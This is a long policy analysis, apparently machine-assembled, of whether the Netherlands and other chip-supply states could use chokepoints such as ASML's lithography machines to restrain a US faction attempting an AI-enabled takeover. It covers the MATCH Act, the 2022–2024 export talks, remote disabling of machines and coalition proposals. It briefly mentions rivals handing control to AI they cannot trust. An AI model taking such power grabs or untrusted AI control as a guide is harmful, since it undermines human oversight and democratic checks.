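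The same delay might not apply to factories in the United States. ASML makes light sources in San Diego and has its largest research base outside Europe in Connecticut. The US government could order staff there to keep supporting American factories, even if the Dutch government told ASML's headquarters to stop. The factories would then keep some of their expert help, though they would eventually need parts that only Europe makes, above all the mirrors from Zeiss.

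ASML may also have a faster way to stop its machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable the machines at its Taiwanese customer, TSMC, if China invaded. The Dutch had asked after American officials privately raised the danger. The Bangkok Post's version adds that the Netherlands had run simulations. According to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), TSMC gave the same assurances.

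Several outlets carried the story, including the South China Morning Post in *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, but they all rely on the Bloomberg report, so they aren't independent confirmation. The report concerns a company's technical ability to disable machines in Taiwan. It doesn't establish that the Dutch government has the authority to order ASML to do so, or that ASML could disable machines in an Arizona factory if the owner had disconnected them from outside networks.

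Even if this off-switch worked everywhere, it would stop only the factories, and the data centres would keep running. Using it in Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips to the allies as well as the host, so the host would keep its share of the total.

### What the United States could make for itself

A host state trying to outlast a cut-off would have to replace its imports of logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Of these, the United States has made the most progress on wafers. TSMC operates a factory in Arizona, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for its Blackwell AI chips. Training workers, getting permits and building up local suppliers have been slow, and the plant is a long way from replacing TSMC's production in Taiwan.

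The Arizona factory also belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. An American government could take control of the building, but it would still need TSMC's engineers and production methods, along with Japanese photoresist. If Taiwan recalled its staff, output would probably fall well before the machines wore out.

Packaging is further behind, and the Arizona factory still depends mostly on Taiwan for it. Amkor, an American company, said in October 2025 that it expected to start production at a new packaging plant in Arizona in early 2028.

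The American memory company Micron has made most of its advanced memory in Asia, so Japan and Taiwan would have some control over its supply. SK Hynix plans to begin packaging high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028, but the plant would stack memory chips from South Korea, so the earlier steps would remain abroad.

Lithography machines would be the last of its allies' supplies that a government could replace. Americans did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Intel organised a research consortium after Congress cut government funding in 1996, and ASML later bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, and its licence to use the technology. Factories began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Dylan cites estimates that development cost tens of billions of dollars.

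Engineers have proposed several alternatives to ASML's machines. Analysts most often mention nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The stamp has to keep extremely fine features intact through repeated use, and Canon has not solved that problem despite years of investment. Even if Canon succeeded, the United States would depend on a different ally, Japan. Other researchers are working on drawing patterns with many electron beams at once, or on materials that arrange themselves into patterns.

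Two American start-ups are developing new lithography technology. xLight is building a particle accelerator as a new source of EUV light, and the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in the company. The light source would still need the rest of a machine like ASML's, including Zeiss's mirrors. Substrate, in San Francisco, is developing X-ray lithography and said in October 2025 that it hoped to be producing chips by 2028. Showing that a machine can print fine lines is much easier than running it all day in a factory with few defects, and EUV took many years to get from demonstration to production.

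These plans suggest that the United States could make some complete AI chips at home by around 2028 to 2030, using lithography machines it already has and at least some imported memory and chemicals. It probably could not do without allied lithography until well into the 2030s. These dates are rough estimates, and a government willing to accept older, less efficient chips could manage sooner.

### Does using a chokepoint hasten its replacement?

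Critics of export controls usually warn that the target will learn to make whatever it can no longer buy. The Dutch government fears that the American bill on servicing would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to IO+. CNAS concedes that American controls have intensified China's efforts, but argues that continued trade helps China too, because its engineers learn from the foreign machines they buy and from the people who service them. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, before the recent controls, so they were going to seek self-sufficiency in any case.

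The debate over China's motives doesn't settle how fast it can succeed. CNAS says Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars and still cannot make advanced chips at scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory. Over a few years, controls seem to have increased China's effort much more than its output. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes a chokepoint will last, though China started a long way behind.

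The United States would start much further ahead because it already has the leading chip designers, three of the main equipment makers and part of ASML's supply chain. A Dutch threat would also strengthen the case in Congress for funding domestic substitutes, whatever they cost. Dylan, who interviewed former American officials, reports that some similarly worried the foreign direct product rule would weaken US leverage by leading allies to "design out" American components.

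A threat also gives its target time to stockpile. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would now hurt them much less. An American government that expected trouble with the Netherlands could likewise buy extra machines and spare parts while relations were still good. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, so the Dutch would probably notice a large order, but it would look much like the orders they already welcome from American factories.

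## Has ASML given the Netherlands influence over Washington?

If the chip supply chain restrains the American government at all, this should be easiest to see in American dealings with the Netherlands. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and the Dutch government controls its export licences. The two governments have argued for years about which machines ASML may sell to China. Those arguments weren't about misuse of AI in the United States, but they show whether American officials worried about what the Dutch could withhold.

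Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied the talks of 2022 to 2024 by interviewing senior former officials from both governments. Dylan treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning one where influence would be most expected. If a monopoly this strong gave the Netherlands little influence, weaker chokepoints probably give other countries even less.

The evidence is thin in places. Dylan appears to have published only a preview, which is based on a few weeks' research and doesn't give the number of interviewees. The officials were recalling decisions they had helped to make. The talks all took place under President Biden, who had come to office promising to repair American alliances.

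### The talks of 2022 to 2024

The talks concerned immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines. The Dutch had barred EUV exports to China since 2019, so Chinese factories were making advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times on immersion machines. According to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times, only about 40% of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. China's biggest chipmaker, SMIC, nonetheless uses the method to make AI processors for Huawei.

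The table gives the sequence of controls as Dylan describes it. The nanometre figures measure how far one layer of a chip's pattern may be out of line with the layer beneath, so a lower figure means a more precise machine.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Agree, in an unpublished deal, to limit exports of immersion machines to China |
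| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines (1.50 nm or less) |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires American licences for less precise Dutch machines (above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm) going to advanced Chinese factories |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes export licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires Dutch licences for the less precise machines too |
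| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The October 2023 measure was the first in this series in which Washington claimed authority over Dutch machines. Such claims normally depend on how much of a foreign product's value comes from American parts. Washington set the minimum at zero for these machines, so any American part was enough.

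The Dutch regained formal control of the licences a year later by adopting Washington's limits themselves. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, ASML then told its shareholders that licensing for two of the models would move from Washington to The Hague.

Some of this sequence looks like the result of Dutch bargaining. The United States restricted its own companies first, at considerable cost to the equipment maker Lam Research. Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said publicly that allies had wanted America to put "skin in the game", and called the controls a "down payment". The controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

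In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The American rule of October 2023 may even have suited the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had left it no choice.

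Dylan doubts that much of this reflected Dutch influence. Washington would not have imposed the first controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the months between the deal and the Dutch controls were not a concession. When American officials learned how many machines were reaching China, they objected, and the Dutch soon revoked the licences. One former American official said the Netherlands had acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

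Outsiders cannot easily check either reading. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* points out that the Dutch could switch their review of some applications from "case by case" to "presumption of denial" without publishing the change.

The Dutch government also had less control over ASML than the company's monopoly might suggest. Interviewees saw the close relations between the two as a Dutch strength, and said they had joined calls and negotiated together. But ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told Fortune (2023) that the company had no representatives in the talks between the governments, which he called "geopolitical, not geobusiness". Later that year, the number of machines going to China surprised the Dutch government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. A government that doesn't know how many machines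 ASML is shipping, or where, would find it hard to use the threat of stopping shipments as leverage.

### Did Washington fear Dutch retaliation?

Washington could have settled the dispute much sooner by using the foreign direct product rule, which needs no Dutch agreement. One former official described the rule to Dylan as a "pistol on the table". Another said it would have been very easy to use.

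Dylan asked the former officials why they had waited. None of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation. Apart from concern that allies would design products without American parts, the main reason was that Biden's officials valued their alliances and preferred to persuade allies rather than coerce them. In hindsight, many thought they should have gone further and acted faster.

The former officials most likely didn't mention fearing Dutch retaliation because the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from the United States and nobody in Washington expected them to. One interviewee found the idea of Dutch retaliation "sort of hard to imagine". The officials' silence doesn't prove they had no such fear, since they may not like to admit that a small ally had frightened them. But they were willing to admit that they had been too lenient, which makes it less likely that they were simply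 protecting their reputations.

For two years Washington held back from using a rule that its officials thought would work, because they valued voluntary cooperation. But a government attempting capture would probably care much less about its allies' goodwill.

### Does ASML meet the conditions for influence?

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle-sized country real influence over a leading power only under three conditions. The leading power must be unable to replace the asset easily. Cutting off access must hurt the leading power more than the smaller country. And the smaller country must be able to withstand retaliation, at least for long enough to matter.

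ASML meets the condition on replacement, at least for EUV machines, because no other company sold any in 2025. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records 48 in that year's sales, fewer than the figure of about 70 a year that Dylan gives. American dependence on ASML may be growing. Amuse on X reports that Tesla has ordered most of the initial equipment for a research chip factory in Austin. Elon Musk also plans a much larger plant in Texas, with a first phase costing over $16.8 billion, and wants to use an Intel production process designed to accommodate ASML's most advanced machines.

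Whether the Netherlands or the United States would lose more from a cut-off depends on how much the Dutch cut off. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* puts the American share of ASML's sales at 12% in 2025. If that is a share of machine sales, as the article's figure for China is, it comes to about €2.9 billion. The Netherlands could probably bear that loss more easily than the United States could bear idle factories. But if the Dutch cut off only factories in the United States, TSMC's factories in Taiwan would still make chips for Nvidia. To seriously damage American AI companies, the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, ASML's largest customer, which would also harm Taiwan.

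Dylan describes a full confrontation over EUV as "mutually assured destruction at best". Such a confrontation would hurt the Dutch economy too. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union. Europe provides less than 1% of its revenue, so it has almost no home market to replace lost sales abroad.

ASML fails the condition on retaliation because Washington could stop supplies it needs. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and depends on its American subsidiaries for light sources and for the tools that find defects at EUV scale. If Washington stopped those supplies, the United States would also lose new EUV machines.

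Washington could hurt the Netherlands in other areas with less harm to itself. *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition* notes that the United States is the country's most important security partner. guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that the Dutch rely on American cloud services and financial infrastructure. A Dutch government might hold out if the dispute were only about chips, but Washington would have no reason to limit it to chips.

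Having ASML may even have exposed the Netherlands to more pressure. guywj argues that most Dutch controls on the company have come from American demands, and that Washington would have had less reason to make those demands without ASML. In a Leiden University thesis, van Veen similarly proposes that a company like ASML increases a small state's own power but weakens the power it gets from working with others.

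### Does Washington need Dutch consent?

The opposing argument is that Washington needs Dutch help to keep advanced lithography from China, so the Netherlands can ask for something in return. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, make this case under the name "sovereignty through indispensability". Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, made a similar point in November 2022, saying that "the Americans need us too".

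The best example is from Trump's first term, when ASML was preparing to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to Amuse on X, too little of the machine's value came from American parts for Washington to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore had to raise the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and the machine never went to China. Washington had needed Dutch consent, but it got that consent without making any obvious concession.

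IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* argues that American officials realised in late 2017, during a scare about Chinese 5G networks, that they depended on companies like ASML, and that they have since been trying to gain time to fill the gaps. If that is right, Europe's influence is real but temporary.

Casteels accepts the basic reasoning but thinks it confuses the Netherlands with Europe. Each EU member state issues its own export licences, and Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Dutch would also find it harder to replace American markets and components than Washington would to manage without Dutch consent. Washington can also pressure ASML directly. In mid-2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's executives that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every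 installed machine through remote monitoring.

guywj's objections are about what happens when a country uses its chokepoint. ASML keeps its technical lead partly by working closely with a few leading customers, so cutting one off would deprive it of knowledge as well as revenue. And if everyone knows that using a chokepoint hastens its replacement, the threat becomes harder to believe.

The argument that ASML's indispensability gives the Netherlands influence seems strongest when Washington wants the Dutch to act and has no legal means of acting in their place, as in 2019. The zero threshold and the foreign direct product rule have since given Washington ways to act without Dutch consent, but it would still rather have Dutch inspectors enforce Dutch law than rely on threats from abroad. Dutch influence therefore now rests mostly on Washington's preference for willing cooperation.

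### The MATCH Act

The bill before Congress on selling and servicing machines in China would set a deadline for that cooperation. Its stated aim, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, is to close the gaps that let China buy chipmaking tools from foreign suppliers when American companies can't sell to it. Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8.

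The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, began as a draft dated 27 March. It would give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to stop selling China immersion DUV machines of any precision and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing listed Chinese factories. American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps to comply.

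If an ally didn't comply, American officials would have to control its exports themselves, by claiming direct jurisdiction over its machines, restricting the use of American components in them, or both. They could lift these controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if it later weakened its rules. The Dutch went through the same exchange in 2023 and 2024, but the bill would legally require Washington to carry out its side for five years.

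Some reports put the deadline for allies at eight months instead of 150 days. The House later moved to a 240-day deadline, while the Senate version kept 150 days with a possible 90-day extension, for a maximum of 240. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version would impose the penalty only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine national security.

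#### How much does ASML sell to China?

The Dutch stake in the bill depends partly on China's share of ASML's revenue, and reports of the 2025 figure differ. IO+ and Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) put it at 33% of total revenue. ICTbusiness reports 33% of machine sales only, which the company's accounts suggest is right.

The best estimate of China's share of ASML's total sales is about 29%. ASML's annual report gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from machines and the rest from servicing and upgrades. If China accounted for 33% of machine sales, that would be €8.1 billion, or 25% of total sales. Zhang's figure of 29.1% of total sales would then mean that servicing and upgrades in China brought in another €1.4 billion. This is close to the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that IO+'s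 *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites. Another figure in circulation, 27%, would leave only about €0.7 billion for servicing and upgrades.

ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, and it was 19% in the first nine months, according to Hindustan Times. The fall reduces what the Netherlands would lose by giving in to Washington. It also leaves ASML more dependent on customers such as TSMC, which make chips for American companies, so defying Washington would become riskier.

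#### The Dutch response

The Dutch began by lobbying, and by late June cabinet members had visited Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In a reply to parliament that month, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, said his government shared its partners' security concerns but wanted to judge licence applications individually.

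The Dutch government hardened its tone in November, calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A few days later Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

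Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a POLITICO report cited in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". This partly answers Casteels's objection about Europe, because the EU decides on trade retaliation jointly even though each country issues its own export licences.

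Talk of retaliation remained vague. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the bill affected European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. But he also said the EU would not rush to take a position while the bill was still in Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, relays a Reuters report that if the bill passes, the Dutch plan both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. Neither minister seems to have suggested withholding ASML's machines from American factories.

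#### Did the bill reach the defence package?

By early December the MATCH Act was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it. Congress had not yet released the bill's final text or voted on it.

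The Dutch achieved little in eight months of lobbying. Eastland reports that the bill had changed only slightly, although ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes an earlier amendment that removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool.

It is hard to credit the Dutch with either change. In October three American trade groups, including the chip-equipment industry's association, had urged senators to reconsider the defence bill's export-control amendments. The White House had also reportedly asked Congress to spare production of older chips.

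American politics also seems to have affected the bill's progress more than Dutch objections did. The bill had looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China strengthened its supporters, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026).

The Dutch may still avoid the bill's toughest provisions. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement, and thinks President Trump might decline to apply them because he wants good relations with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Trump didn't enforce those provisions, that would still be weak evidence of Dutch influence, since he might be acting mainly to please China. A later president could also decide to enforce them.

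### Would the Dutch have more influence during a takeover?

In the disputes over China, Washington was trying to stop Dutch sales, and its export controls left the Dutch little choice. During a takeover, it would want ASML to keep supplying American factories, and export controls are much less useful for that. The foreign direct product rule can forbid ASML to ship a machine to Shanghai, but it can't make ASML ship one to Texas if the Netherlands refuses.

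Washington would have to rely on threats instead. It could withhold Californian light sources, but then ASML could not build the machines that Washington wanted. Threatening Dutch security or trade would be more effective. A government attempting capture might do this, but Biden's officials deliberately avoided such coercion, so the record of 2022 to 2024 is little guide to how the Dutch would respond.

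The Dutch might also be more willing to confront Washington if they thought an American faction was using AI to escape democratic control. They would have much stronger reasons to do so than in the China disputes, when they were defending part of one company's revenue and their right to make their own decisions, and largely agreed with Washington that China should not have the best machines. But they would be confronting the country that protects them militarily, at a time when its behaviour had become harder to predict.

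Support inside the United States could also matter. The MATCH Act has sponsors in both parties, so the Dutch have been arguing against a near-consensus in Congress. A takeover would probably divide Congress, the courts and the technology companies, and some of them might welcome allied pressure. Disputes over exports to China cannot show whether such support would make that pressure more effective.

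The China disputes moved slowly. Bringing the two countries' controls into line took 20 months from Biden's first conversation with Rutte about immersion machines. In an emergency, the Dutch could refuse new export licences much faster, but that would remove only part of the delay, because existing data centres and factories would keep running at first.

The interviews are most informative about the accidental check, because it works only if officials planning an abuse consider their dependence on the Netherlands and hold back before anyone makes a threat. The former American officials were planning to override Dutch wishes about the Netherlands' most important company, a natural time to think about retaliation, but none of them gave retaliation as a reason to wait. People planning a takeover would have more cause to expect foreign opposition, so they might take the dependence more seriously,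 though that could lead them to stockpile first.

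## Could the supplier states act together against a takeover?

The Netherlands has gained little influence from ASML, partly because the US government can respond to a dispute over chips by pressuring the Netherlands on security, trade or finance. A group of supplier states might be harder to pressure, because together they provide more of what American AI companies need and the US would have to quarrel with several of its closest partners at once.

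### The case for a coalition

In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the venture capitalist Judith Dada proposed such a coalition in June 2026, after Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its best models. She would combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment with Canadian, French and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise in AI security. New technology could make any one of these assets redundant, but Dada argues that the countries holding them could negotiate access to the best American models if they acted together.

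She also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 20% within five years, largely by persuading American firms to build there in return for guaranteed access. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Europe's would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach that share. This would put more installed computing power beyond the reach of American police, although the June directive took effect in foreign data centres too.

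Bargaining for access would be much cheaper than building a rival to the American AI companies. Brookings expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj cites the policy writer Anton Leicht's estimate that a leading AI company outside the United States would cost $500 billion. guywj would therefore have the supplier states try pooling their chokepoints first, and if that failed, the same coalition could still try to build its own models.

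Tom Davidson makes a bolder proposal in an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to very advanced AI. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which could leave other countries economically and militarily powerless. But the United States can't be sure of beating China without its allies, which gives them bargaining power. Under his proposal, the allies would keep supplying chips. In return, their companies would get American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

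For this bargain to work, the suppliers would need an alternative if Washington refused. Davidson thinks China is the only one, so the suppliers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead. He also wants them to have off-switches for American data centres in case Washington later breaks the deal.

Davidson proposes that if the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone else, the allies should demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. He admits that a binding version might require Washington to permanently hand military and political power to AI, and that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

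The coalition could also use medium-sized gas turbines as leverage. Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Europe's Trump Cards*, prefer them to ASML, which they consider a weak source of leverage because its components cross the Atlantic several times during production. Data centres buy these turbines to generate their own electricity when the grid can't supply enough. Siemens Energy dominates the market and builds its main model in Sweden, with important components from Britain. If European customers got priority, Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that delays could cost American cloud companies as much as €50 billion, while Siemens Energy would lose at most €7 billion. That is a better ratio than the Dutch could hope for with ASML, but giving Europeans priority would only delay new data centres, while existing ones would keep running.

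### What could each government legally withhold?

Allied export laws mostly cover goods leaving the country, not their later use. The table draws on CSIS's comparison of those laws.

| Government | Most important goods | Legal basis | Main difficulty in acting against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and parts | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Cannot control chips that other countries make with the machines |
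| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for those machines | Article 9 | These go mainly to ASML, inside the EU |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers and chipmaking equipment | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Its list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Export controls and a law protecting industrial technology | Most of the memory goes to Taiwan for packaging |
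| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | Export controls, including limits on particular buyers | Its strictest rules are aimed at China |

Article 9 lets an EU country restrict exports of goods that are on no international control list, for reasons of public security or "human rights considerations". The Dutch cited it for their 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment. If a government used AI to suppress its opponents during a takeover, the human rights wording could give the Dutch a plausible legal reason to act. The European Commission cannot itself impose such controls on chip technology.

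New controls take months to take effect. The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing its rules only in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile, importing $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Governments could act faster on goods that already need a licence, because officials could stop approving applications.

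Japan has already restricted chip materials going to a friendly country. In July 2019, it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trade partners and required individual licences for several chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal. Suppliers with American factories could likewise move production there, and a US government that controlled those factories could insist on it.

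Services are harder to restrict than goods. Withdrawing ASML's engineers would be one of the faster ways to put pressure on a chip factory, but the allies' export laws restrict services only when they might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch government could refuse to license spare parts, but it would probably need new legal powers to order engineers home from Arizona.

Only Taiwan can easily cut off American customers without cutting off everyone else, and this is the most serious legal limitation on joint action. South Korea could stop sending memory to Taiwan's packaging plants, but that would also halt deliveries to Europe and Japan. South Korean law would not let it approve a finished processor for Frankfurt and forbid the same processor for Virginia. Taiwan could make that distinction when the processor left the island. Without Taiwan, the coalition could cause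 a worldwide shortage, but the United States would keep its share of the world's computing power.

### What could Washington do in return?

European governments depend on the United States for energy and computing as well as defence. The United States supplied nearly 60% of the EU's liquefied natural gas imports in 2025, according to Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026). American companies also have about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* (2026). In a confrontation over AI, a Dutch ministry might therefore have to run its systems on services subject to US government orders.

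Europe is trying to reduce this dependence. ASML has invested €1.7 billion in the French AI company Mistral, and the two are developing computing capacity in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). This investment is tiny compared with the $700 billion that American companies are spending.

Trade pressure may be easier to withstand than it looks. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues report that German exports to the United States fell by 13.4% between April and November 2025, after Trump had raised tariffs, but total German exports barely changed because firms found other buyers. A trade conflict would also hurt the United States. If the seven largest American technology companies each earned 23% of their revenue in Europe, as Meta does, that would come to over $500 billion a year. The assumption is rough, but it suggests that closing the European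 market would quickly turn some of America's most powerful companies against whoever had provoked the closure.

Japan and South Korea would worry more about security. Both have nuclear-armed neighbours, and the United States has troops in both countries and treaties to defend them. The American rule of December 2024 treated South Korea less favourably than the Netherlands and Japan. It covered South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when Korean firms shipped them from South Korea, though Seoul might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

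Taiwan would be the hardest country to recruit. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and most other governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. American law commits Washington to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons but doesn't promise that American forces would fight for it. The American economy's need for TSMC is one of Taiwan's better reasons to hope they would. If Taiwan stopped selling chips to the United States, it would provoke its main protector and weaken that protector's reason to help.

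A faction trying to take control of the United States could pressure Taiwan without threatening it openly, by delaying an arms shipment or calling off a naval patrol. Taiwan therefore has the least freedom of the supplier states to cut off American data centres, even though it has the most effective legal means of doing so.

### Could the suppliers turn to China?

Davidson concedes that threatening to supply China is well outside what most politicians would now consider. He thinks this may change as governments realise how much advanced AI affects their security. The threat would at least involve something the US government already cares about, since it has spent years trying to keep ASML's machines out of China.

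Supplying China is close to useless as an option for Taiwan, because it would mean arming the country most likely to invade. The Dutch could offer China older lithography machines, but not EUV machines if Washington withheld the light sources made in California. South Korea could sell China more high-bandwidth memory, which would remove one of the main limits on Chinese AI production. But that would greatly help an authoritarian government, and Seoul could not take the memory back once relations with Washington improved.

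The threat might also help the people it was meant to stop. An American faction seeking emergency powers could truthfully say that allies were about to arm China. Members of Congress and judges who opposed the faction might still support it against a foreign threat. If the allies carried out their threat, they would weaken one government that was misusing AI by strengthening another that faces even fewer domestic limits.

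Davidson acknowledges that a world with more independent powers might have more wars, that rival countries might race to build dangerous technology or hand control to AI they can't trust, and that biological weapons could be harder to contain. He still favours giving middle-sized countries more power, because if the United States became globally dominant and its political system then failed, the failure would be global.

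### Would Washington deal with each capital separately?

guywj thinks the coalition might collapse because Washington would pick off its members one by one. This would be easiest where members compete. If the Netherlands withheld DUV machines, for instance, Nikon and Canon could sell more of theirs, so Washington would gain a good deal from an agreement with Japan. No agreement with Japan would produce an EUV machine, however. The Netherlands would keep that chokepoint even if all its partners gave in, but it would face the American retaliation alone.

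A country might also leave the coalition for good reasons. A Chatham House analysis of how middle-sized countries can secure advanced AI argues that the most coherent strategy for many of them is to align with one superpower. They would get guaranteed access, security and lower costs, but give up the collective leverage they could gain by allying with one another. If coalition members expect one of them to accept such an offer, each has a reason to accept first and get better terms.

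Even within the EU, agreement is hard to reach. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* finds that member states have no unified position on China, which would matter if the coalition's main threat involved selling to China. The EU also isn't part of Pax Silica, the American initiative on secure chip supplies, so it can't build a common position with the Asian suppliers there. EU governments did support the Dutch over the MATCH Act in November 2026, but they gave up little by doing so.

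### The Greenland dispute of January 2026

On 17 January 2026, President Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, to last until the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% on 1 June. The countries were Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, two of which are supplier states. All eight had sent small numbers of military personnel to Greenland, according to the Reuters report *Trump's Greenland tariffs prompt calls for unprecedented EU counter-steps* (The Financial Express, 2026). Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) interprets the choice of targets as an attempt to divide the EU, since only six of its 27 members were on the list.

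Edwards (2026), in *7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically*, reports that the investment bank Macquarie proposed that Europe respond to the United States by taxing exports that Americans would find hard to replace, such as chipmaking equipment. He adds that losing access to ASML, which makes such equipment, would create logistical problems for many American technology companies. Macquarie was advising investors on what Europe might do, and no European government seems to have made the proposal policy.

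The EU had a more conventional response ready. In 2025 it had prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods and then suspended them until 7 February 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*. It could also turn to the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that it had never used. The law allows the EU to answer economic pressure from other countries by restricting trade and investment and excluding foreign companies from public contracts.

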